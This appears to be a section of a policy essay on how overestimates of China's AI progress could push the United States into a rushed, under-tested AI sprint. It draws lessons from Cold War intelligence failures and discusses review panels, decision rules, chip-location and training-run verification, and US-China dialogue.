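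*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the objection that China would catch up. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for precautions that take weeks or a few months. But in September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, which is longer than any recent estimate of the American lead. For a delay that long, the United States would have to widen its lead through tighter export controls, or China would have to slow down as well. Chinese companies might slow somewhat anyway, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

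Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China allows. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then seek a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have American developers resume work as slowly as they could without losing. Even a government that sincerely followed this advice would need to know how close China was, and would probably speed up if it overestimated Chinese progress.

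## What could keep a mistaken fear from setting the pace?

Evidence that a rival is less advanced than feared can slow a project only if somebody discovers it, the people in charge hear it, and the schedule depends on it. In the older projects, this process broke down at different points. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap but couldn't tell Congress why. Kennedy's officials learned from satellites that the gap didn't exist but still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, so better intelligence alone would have changed little in 1961.

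### Reviewing the estimate

The obvious way to correct an estimate is to have somebody else check it. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders see the agency's secret material and write competing estimates. Two panels studied technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet aims. Its chairman, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, and most of its members already thought the CIA was too complacent.

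Pipes and his colleagues were right to complain that CIA analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But their own reasoning was often worse. They suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed a new way of finding submarines without listening for them, though they had no evidence that it had. They also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235, according to Anne Cahn, who later studied the exercise. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the panel had represented only one part of the range of expert opinion.

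Reviewers can also share the error they are supposed to catch, as the Hyland panel did in 1959 when it still thought the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of missiles. British analysts made different assumptions and forecast more accurately. A government worried about Chinese AI might learn more from an ally's separate estimate, or from two panels with opposite leanings, than from a single panel of critics.

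It could also borrow a test from Jeffrey Friedman's survey of military and civilian officials. Half the reviewers would estimate the chance that China is sprinting towards AGI, and the other half the chance that it isn't. If the two averages add up to well over 100 per cent, the reviewers are leaning towards whatever the question suggests. Forecasts with numbers and dates would help, because somebody could score them later. Nobody could have scored Team B's suggestion about submarines, because Team B treated a lack of evidence as support for it.

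### Telling the people who do the work

General Groves kept the news about Germany from most of his scientists. Telling them might not have slowed the project much, since hardly anyone left when the truth became clear. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. The petition went through Groves, who delayed it, and Truman never saw it. The signatories knew that Germany had surrendered, but they could not reach the president without going through Groves.

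Engineers on a single national AI project would need both information about a rival's progress and a way to raise objections. If a manager wants to shorten a safety test because China is supposedly three months away, the engineers running the test should know the full range of the estimate and how confident the analysts are, though they don't need to know the sources. A few of them could have clearance to see the rest and the right to take objections to the congressional intelligence committees. They might also improve the estimate, because they know which problems a rival still has to solve.

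Each additional person who reads an estimate of a rival's progress could leak it, and the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos. But an estimate without its sources would probably be less valuable to a spy than the AI's design, which many of the engineers reading the estimate would already know.

### Writing down what evidence would count

By April 1945 Groves knew that Germany would have no bomb, but work on the American bomb continued. Nobody had decided in advance what should change if the German threat disappeared. A project could begin with a written rule stating what evidence about the rival would mean it should stop rushing, and what evidence would justify dropping a safety check.

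Leaders can roughly calculate when skipping a test makes sense. Suppose the test takes two months and would catch a fault that otherwise has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that leaders think losing the race would be half as bad as the disaster. Skipping the test then makes sense only if the delay would raise the chance of losing by more than 10 percentage points.

The two-month delay for the test changes the result only if the rival finishes during those two months, so a report that the rival is close isn't enough to decide whether to skip the test. If the analysts think the rival is equally likely to finish at any time in the next two years, and the project will also finish within that period, the chance is 2/24, or about 8 per cent, and the test should go ahead. If they can narrow the period to one year that still includes the two months, the chance rises to 2/12, or about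 17 per cent, and on these invented numbers the project should skip the test.

When planners weigh each possible date for a rival's success by its likelihood, a vaguer estimate spreads the danger over more months, so a two-month delay for testing is less likely to decide the race. Weak intelligence about a rival is therefore often a reason to keep the test. Worst-case planning has the opposite effect, because planners move the deadline forward as the estimate gets vaguer.

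OpenAI has published a commercial rule of this kind. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company first had to confirm that the risk had really changed, and it had to announce the adjustment publicly. Unlike a competitor's release, which anyone can see, the evidence for a government's rule would be mostly secret, so somebody outside the project would need to check that it met the standard.

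A sprint may be easier to stop if it ends by default. Congress could let the special funding and priority lapse every six months unless officials certified in writing that the evidence about the rival still justified them. After 1961, nobody wanted to be blamed for cutting the missile programmes if Moscow caught up. With an expiry date, officials would also have to take responsibility for continuing a programme.

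A frightened president could ignore such a rule or ask Congress to change it, but the rule would still make some bad arguments harder to use. Under it, Michael Kuiken, who proposed the congressional commission's Manhattan Project for AI, would have to name evidence that would end the sprint.

### What inspectors could verify

Rival states have let each other observe their territory and weapons tests before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. The paper also describes the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed quality. The host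 country may inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply one of its own.

AI would be harder to inspect, because the most important facts about a project lie inside its computers.

| Question about a rival | What could answer it today | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Where are its largest data centres? | Satellite photographs | Well, for very large sites |
| How many advanced chips does it have? | Factory output, sales and customs records | Fairly well, apart from smuggled and rented chips |
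| How good are its released models? | Independent tests | Well, within days or weeks |
| What is a data centre computing? | Spies, or records that the owner provides | Poorly |
| How good are its unreleased models and algorithms? | Spies and leaks | Poorly |
| Has it finished its safety tests? | The developer's word, or inspectors inside the project | Poorly without inspectors |

Better chip tracking could improve the second answer. A server at a known location can send a chip a message, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre had not moved to Shanghai, but the delay wouldn't show what the chip was being used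 for.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find that out. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, repeat small parts of the recorded training and see whether the fingerprints matched. If a secret run had used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

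1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Inspectors would hardly need a larger sample if the country had ten times as many chips. But they can sample only the chips they know about, so the method depends on a nearly complete register. Newer training methods also make checking harder, because models now produce huge amounts of text while they learn, and from outside this can look like ordinary service to customers. The United States and China have no agreement that would allow such checks.

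### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI, though they have talked more about accidents and military use than about the pace of development. The delegations at their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

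Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume an official dialogue. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but their statements used different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, uses "AI"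 throughout.

The gaps matter more than the differences in wording. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

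Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that used AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cites only his remarks as evidence of the agreement, not a written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

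Even if both governments keep this promise, they can still develop AI as fast as they like, because it limits only their use of AI in war. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the agreement has nothing to do with competition, and reports that he wants American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, such as treating a malfunctioning AI as a deliberate attack. But neither government would learn from it how far the other had got, and either could use it to bluff. Exchanging testing methods would help more with judging a rival's progress. If both governments tested released models in the same way, they would have less to argue about, although neither could test a model that the other kept secret.

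### Doing safety research together

Sharing safety methods with an enemy has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from avoiding an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

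AI safety research is harder to separate from the technology it protects. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers was partly a safety technique, but it also made models much more useful. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require secret knowledge about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues therefore compare several fields and find that research on verification and shared protocols is among the more suitable for cooperation. Verification research would also help with mistaken fear, since better methods could let each side see more of what the other was doing.

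### Can openness backfire?

Two rivals that learn they are nearly level may both cut corners, as some of the mathematical models predict. This objection is weaker for AI in 2026, because both governments already know from China's released models that the gap is a matter of months. Neither can see whether the other has ordered a sprint or stopped testing properly. Proof that a rival is still doing its safety tests gives a state a reason to be patient without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind the rival is. The objection becomes stronger near the end of a race, when a state might have to show its best unreleased model to prove anything useful.

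Inspectors could also steal methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that someone could pass on a company's key ideas in a one-hour call, so even a short visit might give away too much. Equipment for checking a data centre carries a similar risk, since a rival could hide a weakness in anything the two sides build together. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, partly because American politicians had called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors.

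The usual proposal is a check that gives only a yes or no, run on equipment both sides have examined, much as the Open Skies countries examined each other's aircraft. AI might eventually help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AGI could monitor arms control agreements. In principle, such a system could read a rival's secret code and report only a yes or no. Both governments would first have to trust the system, which would be hard if they already feared losing control of AI.

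A host can deceive inspectors by showing them an honest site and hiding another. That makes a clean inspection weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose that Washington sees a 40 per cent chance of a secret Chinese sprint, and that inspectors would miss such a sprint half the time. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25 per cent.

A government that had decided in advance to sprint only if the probability of a rival sprint was above 35 per cent should now hold back, even though the inspection could easily have missed something. But it must be honest about how much the inspectors could miss. If they would miss nine sprints in ten, the probability falls only to 37.5 per cent, which is still above the threshold, so the government should sprint.

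Even a successful inspection may not influence the people who set the pace. In December 1991 Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, toured former American weapons sites and became convinced that the United States had ended its own programme. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that the American programme continued, which would have helped them justify theirs.
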